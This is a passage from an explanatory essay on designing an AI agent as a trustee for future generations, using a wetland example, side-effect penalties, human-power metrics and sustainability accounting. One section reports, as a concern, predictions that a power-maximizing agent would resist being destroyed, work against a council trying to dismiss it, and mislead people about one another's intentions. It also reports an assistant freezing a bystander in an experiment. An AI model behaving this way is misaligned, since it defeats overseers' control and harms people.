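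In a second version of the model, people also enjoy the stock itself, as they might enjoy a forest, so they keep some of it forever. Suppose the discount rate is 2%, the first unit of consumption adds one unit of welfare, and the yearly welfare from the stock is the logarithm of its size. If tastes never change, people stop using the resource when 50 units remain. They would stop at 75 if they put 50% more weight on the stock, and at 25 if they put 50% less. While future tastes are uncertain, the best stock to keep is between 25 and 75. It can be above or below 50, and it is below 50 when there is only a small chance that people will come to value the stock more.

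In the wetland example, uncertainty can also lower the score for preservation until someone can respond to it. If everyone knew that later generations would value the wetland at 50 units of income, "keep" would score 10.02. With even odds of 100 or nothing instead, the score falls to 9.90 because the logarithm penalizes risk. Letting generation 2 decide raises it to 10.03.

For policy, Beltratti and colleagues prefer to express option value as a tax that leads a short-sighted decision-maker to use less of the resource. For an agent that compares only final plans, a drafter could similarly subtract 0.13 from the score of "drain and invest". But the right penalty depends on the odds, the stakes and what people might learn. A flat penalty on everything irreversible would be easier to write, but it would also penalize building a school on a vacant lot.

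### Leaving options for their own sake

In all these calculations, options matter because they raise expected welfare. Other writers think that living people owe options to later people even when those options don't raise expected welfare. Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor, proposed in 1984 that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations. Under her proposal, each generation is both a trustee and a beneficiary of this planetary trust, and must preserve the diversity of the resource base and pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it. Brown Weiss (2024), in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, describes courts and constitutions that have adopted similar duties. In a 2014 case about iron-ore mining in Goa, India's Supreme Court made mining conditional on a trust fund for future generations and ordered an expert committee to find a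 ceiling on yearly excavation. The ceiling leaves ore in the ground that later people can choose whether to use, and the fund compensates them for the ore that is gone.

The lawyer Jeffrey Gaba (2003), in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, finds these duties morally defensible but denies that they follow from a trust. In law, a trust exists because someone, called the settlor, deliberately sets property aside for a purpose, and the trustee's duties depend on that purpose. Nobody obviously did this for the planet, so it is circular to say that we owe things to later people because we are their trustees, since we would need an earlier duty to make us trustees. This objection does not apply to an AI agent's mandate, because the council acts as settlor and can write the terms. The council has to write them in detail, though, because ordinary trust law allows a trustee to sell assets and usually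 puts her in breach of duty if she leaves them unproductive. An agent told only to "act as a trustee" would therefore have a good legal analogy for draining the wetland.

The economist Hans-Peter Weikard argues in *Sustainable Freedom of Choice* (1996) that each generation should pass on opportunities for choice, rather than a level of welfare or a stock of resources. He agrees that options are useful when the future is uncertain, but thinks they also matter in themselves. He imagines a young woman who finds a lawyer's job interesting but studies philosophy or mathematics instead, because she doesn't want all the essential decisions in her life to be already made. On this view, the council would take something from generation 2 by draining the wetland, even if everyone knew that generation 2 would drain it too. The quasi-option value would be zero in that case, because there would be nothing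 left to learn.

Weikard wants generations to have equal freedom, because maximizing total freedom would let one generation take options from another whenever doing so raised the total. He allows people to use up natural resources and replace them with other things as long as essential choices remain, which puts him between weak and strong sustainability. His proposal is attractive as a principle, but an agent can't apply it without a way to compare sets of options. The next section covers formulas for doing this.

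### Deciding which options count

Westeren tries to show that we can know what kinds of options later people need without predicting what they will want. He starts from autonomy, meaning a person's ability to shape her own life by her own values. Later people need the means to pursue their aims, and they also need freedom to form those aims without earlier generations choosing for them. He derives five tests for any policy:

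- It should leave later people what they need to meet their basic needs.
- It should leave them enough meaningful options to make real choices about their lives.
- Those options should suit a wide range of ideas about how to live.
- Its makers should not try to determine what later people value.
- When choosing what to preserve, its makers should steer later people towards present tastes as little as possible.

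Meeting future people's basic needs isn't enough, because people can have those needs met and still not be free, as a well-fed prisoner does. The agent doesn't have to know what future people's tastes will be. It only has to assume that tastes will keep changing and that people will keep differing from one another. Both assumptions support preserving things that people might value for different qualities. Westeren compares the Hungarian steppe, which people may find awe-inspiring, with the rolling hills of southern England, which they may find beautiful. Losing one of several similar steppes matters less than losing the last one or the only awe-inspiring landscape left.

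This gives the agent a question it can research. If there are five similar marshes within an hour's travel, draining one removes little variety, and this argument for keeping it is weak. If the marsh is the region's only wetland, the argument is strong, even if present residents would pay only 50 for it. The council's price doesn't reflect this difference unless residents care about variety.

The philosopher John O'Neill objects that anyone who preserves more than basic necessities is imposing a view of the good life. People save an ancient woodland because they think it is valuable, not so that their descendants can choose between admiring it and pulping it. Westeren replies that options help later people to live autonomously whether or not we value those options ourselves. This partly answers O'Neill, because it explains why an agent might preserve a dull steppe that nobody now visits.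 But the agent still needs a list of the qualities that make one landscape different from another, and present people will write that list. An agent that sorted landscapes by beauty might treat two marshes as duplicates even if one of them held the only local breeding site of a rare frog.

Keeping some options open also hurts people now. Westeren accepts that we have a strong reason not to preserve things that harm us, even if someone might value them later. If the wetland's mosquitoes carried disease, the agent would need a rule for weighing present illness against keeping a later choice open.

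### What preservation gives up

Keeping the wetland also closes options. Gaba points out that using up a resource usually swaps one set of options for another, because people invest the proceeds. If generation 2 doesn't care about the wetland, it can still drain it, but generation 3 will then have 130 instead of 160. No later decision can recover the thirty years of missed investment. The lost income might have paid for a college or a clinic, which also give people choices. An agent told to "keep options open" could easily count the wetland but overlook the college, because the college doesn't exist yet.

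Delay can also become permanent, because the councils of generations 2 and 3 could each repeat the argument for waiting. The agent should therefore state what it expects people to learn and by what date. If they haven't learned it by then, the agent should recalculate without assuming that they still will. Otherwise it could justify endless delay by always predicting that people will know more in a few years.

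Keeping an option open for generation 2 does not keep it open for generation 3. Suppose generation 2 doesn't care about the wetland, drains it and spends the 60 on itself. If the effects match those of "drain and spend" a generation earlier, generation 2 has 160 and generation 3 has 90. The sum for the two is 9.57, compared with 9.47 if generation 2 had invested, so an agent using equal weights would not object. But generation 3 is worse off than if everyone had left the wetland alone. The council can reduce this risk by requiring whoever drains the land to invest the proceeds, or by attaching a similar condition, which would limit generation 2's freedom in order to protect generation 3's.

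Westeren's own rule for balancing these claims, the Trusteeship Principle, is to give the generation with the least autonomy as much autonomy as possible, unless this requires too great a sacrifice from the present generation. The present generation, acting as trustee for later ones, decides how much is too much. He reasons that a generation that gave up its own autonomy could hardly act as a trustee. But this lets the people who would gain most from a low limit on sacrifice set that limit. A council using the rule should fix the limit before it knows which plans it will choose between.

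### When nobody trusts the odds

The score of 10.03 assumes a 50% chance that later people will care about the wetland, and the council may have little reason to believe that figure. An ambiguity-averse agent gives lower scores to plans whose results depend on unknown probabilities. One common rule is to score each plan by the worst probability in a believable range. If the chance that later people will care is between 30% and 70%, "keep, and let generation 2 decide" scores 9.81 under this rule, while "drain and invest" still scores 9.94. The agent therefore drains the wetland, because it is more confident in the income from draining than in later people caring about the wetland.

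The result changes if the investment is also uncertain and might produce only half the expected gains. In the worst case, draining now then gives 9.61 and keeping the choice open gives 9.72. Aversion to ambiguity favours whichever plan has the better-known results, and standard economic forecasts can make development look better known than it is. A drafter who wants the agent to be cautious about irreversible losses should say so directly rather than rely on general caution.

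### Whether a duty to leave options avoids the non-identity problem

Switching from welfare to options doesn't by itself avoid the non-identity problem. If generation 3's members exist only because the council drained the wetland, none of them has fewer options than she would otherwise have had. Westeren responds by attaching rights to the positions that later people will occupy. A member of generation 3 can't say that the council made her worse off, but she can say that it knew someone like her would come along and ignored this. He borrows the idea of rights held in trust from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who applied it to children. An adult can violate such a right while the child is still young by making sure she can't use it when she grows up.

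This is a reasonable basis for a mandate, and it resembles the proposals by Kumar and Hare described earlier. But attaching duties to positions works just as well for income as for options, so it gives no reason to prefer an objective based on options. Autonomy adds to the argument only in extreme cases. Westeren thinks that condemning someone to a life without meaningful choice is a more serious wrong than leaving her with fewer choices, and the more serious wrong doesn't depend on comparing her with a better-off version of herself. Losing one wetland would not leave anyone in generation 3 without meaningful choice.

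A further difficulty is that Westeren defines the positions partly by what their occupants value, and draining the wetland may mean that hardly anyone grows up to value wetlands. If the duty to wetland lovers lapses when there are none, the council can escape it by draining the wetland. If the duty remains, it is hard to say whom the council has wronged. Westeren's ban on trying to determine later people's values would stop the council from draining the wetland to make people indifferent to it, but not from draining it for money and causing the same indifference as a side effect.

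The quasi-option value of 0.13 also depends on how the agent answers the non-identity problem, because it adds up the welfare of whoever lives under each plan. Under Parfit's principle Q, or a mandate to serve whoever lives in the region, the full value counts. An agent with a strict person-affecting view would count the benefit of the later choice only for people who would exist whichever way the council voted. Some of them are already alive, such as the five-year-old in the earlier example, who could be on the council in thirty years when it reconsiders draining the wetland.

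## Measuring how many options people will have

Weikard's principle, that each generation should pass on opportunities for choice, is useful to an agent only if the agent can tell which of two plans passes on more of them. AI researchers have written formulas that might make this comparison, although most of these researchers were trying to stop agents from damaging things that the agents' instructions didn't mention.

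### Penalties for closing things off

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room. The reward has no penalty for breaking a vase in the way, so the agent breaks it if that saves a step. Researchers call such unnecessary damage a side effect, and no designer can list every one in advance.

An early remedy was to give the agent extra reward for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the job requires something irreversible. An agent making an omelette has to break an egg. It then loses the whole extra reward, so that reward no longer discourages it from setting fire to the kitchen.

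*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews two finer measures. Both use a baseline, the world as it would have been if the agent had not acted. Relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, scores each state of the world by how soon the agent could reach it. A state that takes *N* steps to reach scores γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where γ is slightly below 1, and an unreachable state scores 0. The penalty is the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline, ignoring any rises. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a chosen set of reward functions and penalizes rises as well as drops, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

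Suppose later people might want to cut reeds in the wetland, watch herons there, grow barley on the land or build houses on it. Let γ be 0.9 and draining take one step. If the agent does nothing, the scores for these four uses are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, in that order. If it drains the wetland, they are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Relative reachability averages the decreases, so its penalty for draining is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Attainable utility preservation adds up all the changes, increases included, which come to 2.2, and divides by the baseline total of 3.8, for a penalty of 0.58.

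Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) justify this approach in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* by arguing that side effects matter because somebody may later want something else done in the same place. They therefore reward an agent for its ability to complete later tasks, averaged over every state that a later task might call for.

Experiments in small grid worlds compared an extra reward for reversibility with an extra reward for being able to do future tasks. In one world, a box blocked the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushed it into a corner, where it got stuck. Moving the box in any direction made it impossible to return to the starting state, so the agent rewarded for reversibility had no reason to avoid the corner and took the quickest route. The agent rewarded for future tasks pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved. Calculating the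 future-task reward exactly prevented every side effect in the worlds where the calculation could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest world. There, an agent using a neural network to approximate the reward caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

### Choosing the world to compare with

Choosing a baseline turned out to be as hard as choosing a measure. In another of these grid worlds, a person is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. Once she eats it, no later task can involve the dish, so an agent rewarded only for keeping future tasks possible takes it away from her. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To prevent it, they give the agent no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible anyway. They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive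 to interfere.

There are several ways to define what would have happened "anyway". If the agent compares the present with the day it was switched on, it will resist every change, even townspeople planting trees. Naiff and Goel also consider comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted, which gives the agent a reason to undo its own earlier actions. Undoing them is sometimes right. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. But undoing an action decades later can do great harm, because people have built their lives around the change. An agent that once helped to drain a marsh would have a reason to flood the houses that now stand there.

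A third possibility is to compare with what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent's past mistakes then become part of the baseline. If it has opened a door, and leaving the door open will break a vase, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car is entering a bend. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with a world in which the agent never acted, while Naiff and Goel suggest that a compromise, in which the agent undoes only its recent effects, may be better.

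Choosing among these baselines does not solve a more basic problem for a trustee of future people. If the council is about to drain the wetland, draining is the default outcome, and Krakovna and colleagues do not count bad default outcomes as the agent's side effects. An agent with a do-nothing baseline would therefore get no credit for objecting. Interfering with the default is a fault in a household robot, but it is much of what the council appoints a trustee to do.

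These penalties also measure what the agent can reach, but future people's options depend on what people can reach. Generation 3 gains little if only the agent could restore the wetland. Naiff and Goel add that an agent can evade a limit on the growth of its abilities by building a second agent that the limit doesn't cover.

### One person's power in bits

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham measure what people can reach instead. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed making this measure an AI agent's whole objective. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the formulas and derived most of their structure from axioms.

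The agent works from a list of goals that people might have, without trying to learn what anyone wants. This seems ideal for representing people who don't exist yet. But the agent needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make and the social norms they would follow. For generation 3, that model also has to be a forecast.

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the wetland is still wet. The agent first works out how capable a person is of reaching each goal:

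*C* = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise *C* = γ<sub>h</sub> × the expected value of *C* one step later.

The discount γ<sub>h</sub> is slightly below 1, so *C* is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced for delay. Because *C* lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the calculation by having enormous wants. But the reduction for delay lowers *C* for long projects. If γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.99 a year, a goal that is certain to be reached in a century, such as growing a mature forest, has a *C* of only 0.37.

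The agent then combines the person's capabilities into her individual power:

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*<sup>ζ</sup>,

where the sum runs over the listed goals. The reliability parameter ζ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Leaving delay aside, a person who can reach any of four goals for certain has log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, each goal contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and she has log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain outcome. With ζ = 1 she would have had 1 bit, as though she could choose freely between two goals. (Several of the paper's own examples share a simplification with these. They drop the requirement that the list always include a goal that already holds, which would keep *I* from falling below 0.)

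Because the measure uses a logarithm, the bits from independent choices add up. Someone who can choose among four homes and, separately, among eight jobs has 2 + 3 = 5 bits, because there are 32 combinations. The argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, while a person whose outcome is picked by chance alone has (1 − ζ) log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, which equals −log<sub>2</sub> *k* when ζ = 2.

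Unlike quasi-option value, power counts an option even if nobody will ever use it, as Weikard wanted.

### Adding up people, time and risk

Aggregate power at one moment is

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>,

where the sum runs over people. The inequality parameter ξ sets how much the formula favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have *P* = −log<sub>2</sub>(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, *P* = −log<sub>2</sub>(0.25 + 1), or about −0.32, although the two still have 2 bits between them.

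In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two things. No gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. But gains to several people together can. If three people have 1 bit each, raising two of them above 2 bits justifies taking away the third person's only choice. Under the general formula in the 2026 paper, ξ would have to be about 13.3 to protect one person against gains to everyone else in a town of 10,000.

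The agent next combines moments and uncertain outcomes into long-term power:

*L* = −log<sub>2</sub> E[(Σ γ<sub>r</sub><sup>*t*</sup> 2<sup>−η*P*</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>].

The sum runs over time, and E is the expected value over possible futures. The discount γ<sub>r</sub> sets the weight given to later power. A higher η makes the agent prefer power that stays steady over time, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. Suppose, with η = 1, that *P* at a single moment will be 3 or 1 bits with equal probability, for an average of 2. The agent values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 1.68 bits if ρ = 1, and a guaranteed 1.46 bits if ρ = 2.

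### Maximizing softly

An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would exploit any flaw in the measure. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some aspects of power, so their agent maximizes softly, choosing at random but with higher probabilities for better actions. If *Q* is the long-term power that the agent expects after an action, the probability of choosing that action is proportional to 2<sup>β<sub>r</sub>*Q*</sup>. In their 2025 experiment, β<sub>r</sub> ended at 5. At that value, if the agent has two possible actions and one scores 1 bit lower, it chooses the lower-scoring action with probability 1/33, or about 3%.

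A small chance of making a worse move does little harm when the agent can correct the move later, but draining a wetland is permanent. If the agent faced the choice every year and the gap stayed at 1 bit, it would have about a 60% chance of draining the wetland within 30 years. A council using soft maximization should therefore let the agent recommend irreversible actions but not take them.

The only evidence that the objective works in practice is one small experiment in the 2025 paper. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid world, and the agent did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way.

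Heitzig and Potham analyse simple models to predict other ways the agent would behave. Because people make mistakes, the agent would limit how many options it offers. It would offer roughly 19 options to a person who would choose correctly among that many about half the time. It would also ask for confirmation before obeying, and would ask once if people err 10% of the time and discount each step by 1%.

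Some of the predictions should worry a council. The agent would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because its permanent loss would leave them with less power. It could therefore work against a later council that wanted to dismiss it. The agent might also mislead people about one another's intentions if accurate beliefs would leave them all with less power, as could happen if people who share a pasture each knew that the others planned to overgraze it.

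### Births, deaths and later generations

Heitzig and Potham designed the formula for people who interact with the agent, and it gives odd results when the number of people changes. With ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits has *P* = 2. If a second person with 2 bits is born and the first still has 2 bits, *P* falls to 1. Each doubling of the population lowers *P* by 1 bit, unless everyone also gains a bit.

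The cause is an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, under which adding an infinitely powerful person leaves *P* unchanged. Adding anyone with finite power therefore lowers *P*. In population ethics terms, the axiom sets a critical level that no life can reach. If draining the wetland made room for houses, the agent would count each new resident against the plan, however many options she had. This happens to protect the wetland, but it would also give the agent a reason to oppose a maternity ward.

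The 2026 paper says only that problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings. It doesn't discuss how a death changes *P*, which depends on whom the designer keeps on the list of people. Suppose there are two people with 2 bits each, so that *P* is 1, and one dies. If she stays on the list with 0 bits, *P* falls to −0.32. If the designer removes her, *P* rises to 2, and under this rule an empty region would score infinitely high. If the list instead includes everyone who might ever live, never being born counts as having no power, so the agent would always gain by creating more people.

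Adding generations causes a similar problem, because each one with finite power lowers *L*. Suppose η and ρ are 1, each generation is one period, and γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.74 per generation, or about 0.99 a year. If generation 2 has a *P* of 2 and the calculation stops there, *L* is 2. If generation 3 follows with the same *P*, *L* is only 1.20. An agent could therefore prefer a plan that left the region empty after generation 2. To prevent this, the designer has to compare all plans over the same number of generations and give an abandoned region a *P* of 0, which lowers *L* for the plan that empties the region to about 0.01.

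Even with a fixed number of generations, the formula favours earlier people. One of its axioms, impatience, requires that moving power to an earlier date always raise the score. If generation 2 has a *P* of 2 and generation 3 has 1, *L* is 0.69. If the two values are swapped, *L* is 0.55. Heitzig and Potham call most of their axioms about time standard, including this one, and don't argue for it separately. Impatience is pure time preference applied to power, and an agent meant to protect future people has no better reason to accept it for power than elsewhere. Their proof uses the axiom only to force γ<sub>r</sub> below 1, so a drafter with a fixed time span can drop it and set γ<sub>r</sub> to 1. *L* is then 0.42 in both cases.

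The simplest way to stop *P* from depending on population size is to divide its sum by the number of people. Two people with 2 bits each then score 2, the same as one person with 2 bits. This gives up the focus on disempowerment. Also, if one person has 2 bits and another has 1, driving out the second raises *P* from 1.42 to 2, but the beneficiary clause suggested earlier would prevent that.

The formula handles the non-identity problem better. It depends only on how power is distributed, not on who holds it, so it can be used to compare two possible versions of generation 3 that are the same size but contain different people, much as Parfit's principle Q can.

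### How the list of goals decides the result

Someone still has to write the list of goals. Suppose a member of generation 3 might want to visit a living wetland, buy a large house or study abroad. Under "keep", she can certainly visit the wetland and has a 50% chance of affording either of the others. Under "drain and invest", she can certainly afford both, but there is no wetland. The table shows her power with ζ = 2 for this list and for two longer lists that divide the same wants into more specific goals.

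| Goals on the list | Keep | Drain and invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wetland goal, 2 that need money | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 wetland goals, 2 that need money | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 wetland goals, 6 that need money | 2.17 | 2.58 |

Replacing "visit a living wetland" with "watch herons", "cut reeds" and "skate in winter" makes "keep" the better plan. Listing six things to buy instead of two reverses the ranking again. Her life is the same in every row, and a drafter could reach either result with a reasonable list.

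Heitzig and Potham recognize that a designer might split some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest treating every state in the agent's model of the world as one possible goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the measure is then distorted by how finely the model divides each part of the world. If people can control the wetland's water level with a sluice, they have 1 bit if the model records only "wet" or "dry", and 4 bits if it records 16 water levels. Krakovna and colleagues have the same problem because they give every possible state equal weight. They suggest learning better weights from human feedback, which unborn people can't give.

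Even if goals were split more carefully, gained options would still cancel out lost ones in a total. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection to an older measure, empowerment, which scores how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase and the vase broke, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for lost empowerment would miss the damage. Relative reachability captures the damage because it counts only losses. A trustee could likewise report what each plan makes impossible separately from what it makes possible. The council would then see that draining ends heron-watching permanently, even if the total number of options rises.

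### Helping one person at another's expense

Raising one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how often this happens in 400 small, generated grid worlds, each containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither training reward accounted for the bystander.

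Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 worlds and gives the share in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a random one would have.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
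| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the choice of objective mattered most for the most capable assistants. When an assistant pursuing the user's goal could freeze the bystander, it froze her whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise. The assistant that maximized empowerment already expected her to move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

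In other worlds, the assistant harmed the bystander by staying on her goal or by leaving her trapped in a corner where the user never needed to go. Leaving her there counts as a loss only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. It would not count against a baseline assistant that does nothing, so the rates in the table depend partly on the baseline.

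Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 worlds where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. The experiment used grids of 25 squares and a bystander who never adapted to the assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

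The same mechanism applies to generations, however. An agent that maximized generation 2's power would have no reason to leave anything for generation 3, which is in the bystander's position and can't even get in the way. If the mandate covers all later residents, the score has to include every generation, and the council has to choose how to weight them, as it does for projected welfare.

### Power as a limit instead of a target

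Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a constraint on an agent with a different objective. In one version, the agent may take an action only if the expected future scores at least as well as one in which aggregate power stays at today's level forever. This rule would suit an agent with a veto.

The limit as written has two flaws. *P* falls as the population grows, so a region whose population doubled could fail the test even if everyone kept the same options. The test also compares discounted totals, so it allows later generations to fall below the present level. Suppose *P* is 2 today, η and ρ are 1, and γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.5 per generation. A plan that gives the next generation a *P* of 3 and every later generation 1.6 passes, because its discounted sum is 0.45 and the limit is 0.5.

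A drafter can fix both problems by using average power and checking each generation separately, so that the agent blocks any plan that leaves some generation with less power than people have today. The result still depends on the list of goals. Living people have the wetland and an income of 100, so their power equals generation 3's under "keep". With three wetland goals and two that need money, the agent would block "drain and invest", because generation 3 would have 1.00 bits of power instead of 1.81. With either of the other lists, it would allow the plan. The council therefore has to agree on and publish the list before anyone proposes a plan.

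## Keeping total wealth from falling (weak sustainability)

A limit on lost power requires someone to write a list of goals. Economists have an older limit, weak sustainability, which needs no such list because it is measured in money. It requires each generation to pass on at least as much total wealth as it inherited, counting produced capital, natural capital and human capital (people's skills and health). Under this rule, a council may drain a marsh if it builds something worth at least as much.

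Randall (2020), in *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*, argues that it makes sense to sustain future people's welfare rather than any particular good, because nobody can predict what they will want or what technology they will have. A generation can't hand down welfare directly, but it can hand down wealth. To apply the rule, an agent with a veto has to compare only two totals of wealth, but the prices used to calculate them still require much of the same guesswork about the future.

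### Where the rule comes from

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow asked whether a society that depends on an exhaustible resource, such as oil, could keep its consumption constant forever. He found that under certain assumptions it could, by using less oil each year and building up machines to replace it. A few years later John Hartwick showed that the society must invest all the rent from the resource, which is the sale price minus the cost of extraction, in machines.

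To prove this, suppose extraction is free and machines don't wear out. Output depends on produced capital *K* and the amount of the resource used each year, *R*. An extra unit of capital adds *r* to yearly output, and an extra unit of the resource adds *p*, which is also its price. The rent is *pR*, and the society invests all of it, so *K* grows by *pR* a year.

1. Output changes by *r* × *pR* because capital has grown, and by *p* × Δ*R* because resource use has changed.
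2. Owners leave some of the resource in the ground only if its price rises as fast as money invested elsewhere would grow. So *p* rises by *rp* a year.
3. Investment equals the rent, so it changes by *rp* × *R* because the price has risen, and by *p* × Δ*R* because resource use has changed.
4. Output and investment therefore change by the same amount. Consumption is output minus investment, so it stays constant.

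Randall cautions that, under the stated conditions, a society that reinvests less than the rent can't sustain its welfare, but reinvesting all of it doesn't guarantee sustained welfare. An agent therefore has better grounds for blocking a plan that fails the test than for approving one that passes.

The Pacific island of Nauru is the usual example of the danger of spending resource rents. Phosphate mining made it one of the richest countries per head in the 1970s. The government spent heavily and put part of the income into a trust fund, then lost most of the fund through borrowing and bad investments. By the early 2000s the best phosphate was gone and mining had stripped most of the island's interior. An agent that checked only whether the government had set money aside would have missed the later losses.

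### Genuine savings

Economists check whether a country is following the rule by calculating its genuine savings for the year:

genuine savings = gross saving − depreciation of produced capital − depletion of natural resources − pollution damage + spending on education

School spending is added because ordinary accounts treat it as consumption, although it builds human capital. Suppose a country with an income of 100 saves 20. Its roads and machines lose 11 in value, it uses up 9 of its oil, pollution does 3 of damage, and it spends 4 on schools. Its genuine savings are 20 − 11 − 9 − 3 + 4 = 1. Without counting oil, pollution and schools, the figure would be 9.

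Genuine savings may be positive but still too low if the population is growing. If this country's total wealth is 600 and its population grows by 1% a year, it needs genuine savings of 6 to keep wealth per head constant. The World Bank therefore began publishing the change in wealth per head. This measures whether a country saves enough for its growing population, according to the finance magazine CFI.co (2014).

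### When produced capital can't replace nature

The rule depends on how easily people can replace one kind of capital with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of produced capital to nature when nature becomes 1% more expensive relative to produced capital. The two are good substitutes if the elasticity is above one and closer to complements, like fishing boats and fish, if it is below one.

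Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 of nature, which together produce 100 units of output. The table shows how much capital the economy needs to keep producing 100 units as nature shrinks, under a standard formula that weights capital and nature equally.

| Nature left | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 129 | 133 | 150 |
| 60 | 150 | 167 | 300 |
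| 50 | 167 | 200 | impossible |
| 25 | 225 | 400 | impossible |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never reach twice the amount of nature, however much capital people add. Suppose nature is an oil reserve of 1,000 units and each year's output depends on the oil used that year. The reserve can then support at most 2,000 units of output in total, so a society producing 20 units a year would have to stop within a century, even if it invested all the rent from the oil. Hartwick's rule can't keep consumption constant forever in such an economy unless technology improves.

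Out-of-date prices can hide this failure. If capital and nature each cost 1 per unit at the start, the economy's wealth is 200. When it later has 1,000 units of capital and 40 of nature, its wealth at those same prices is 1,040, more than five times as much. But with an elasticity of 0.5, its output has fallen to 77. Correct prices would reveal the problem, because an extra unit of nature would by then be worth 625 units of capital.

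People have often been too pessimistic about substitution. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) cites Jevons's 1865 warning that coal would run out and the Club of Rome's 1972 forecast of mineral shortages. The predicted shortages have yet to appear, largely because productivity has risen and more plentiful materials have replaced scarce ones. But the report concludes that weak sustainability, on which its main accounts rest, is not appropriate today, because it assumes that no scarce resource is essential to life or to the economy. Strong sustainability addresses the question of which stocks are essential.

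The World Bank reports an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Drupp and colleagues collected 749 estimates of what people would pay for ecosystem services, along with those people's incomes, from 351 studies. If nature were hard to replace, people should become willing to pay much more for it as they get richer. The data imply an average elasticity of 1.3, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.8. For water regulation, the estimate is 1.2, and the range extends below one.

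This is mildly encouraging for the rule, but it describes the tastes of living people and averages over many places, so it is a poor guide to the effect of losing a region's last wetland. It also covers only substitution in what people consume. Damania and colleagues, whose work the World Bank summarizes, linked deforestation to the health of 0.7 million children in 46 countries and found more diarrhoea and stunted growth downstream of cleared forests. In such places, losing natural capital also reduces human capital, and valuing a forest only for its timber leaves out that loss.

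### What the national accounts show

The World Bank and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) both estimate the total wealth of most countries. UNEP calls this inclusive wealth in its *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023), and the World Bank calls it comprehensive wealth. Their latest reports differ on whether wealth per person has grown.

| | World Bank | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 151 countries, 1995–2020 | 163 countries, 1990–2019 |
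| Total wealth per head | up about 21% | down 5% |
| Produced capital per head | up 47% | up over 90% |
| Natural capital per head | renewable down over 20%, nonrenewable down 2.5% | down over 50% |
| Natural capital's share of wealth at the end | 8% | about 18% |

The World Bank attributes such differences to the assets each body includes, how it values them, and how it estimates human capital. An agent applying the rule to the whole world would therefore conclude that the last generation met it under one set of accounts but not the other. Whether UNEP finds a rise or a fall in wealth per head also depends on its method. It reports that total wealth rose by 49% while the population grew from 5.3 to 7.7 billion. Those figures would imply a gain of about 3% per head, so the 5% fall presumably comes from a different way of averaging.

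The accounts are more useful for comparing a country's income with its wealth. In 15% of the countries the World Bank covers, output per head grew while wealth per head fell, as one would expect in a country living off its assets.

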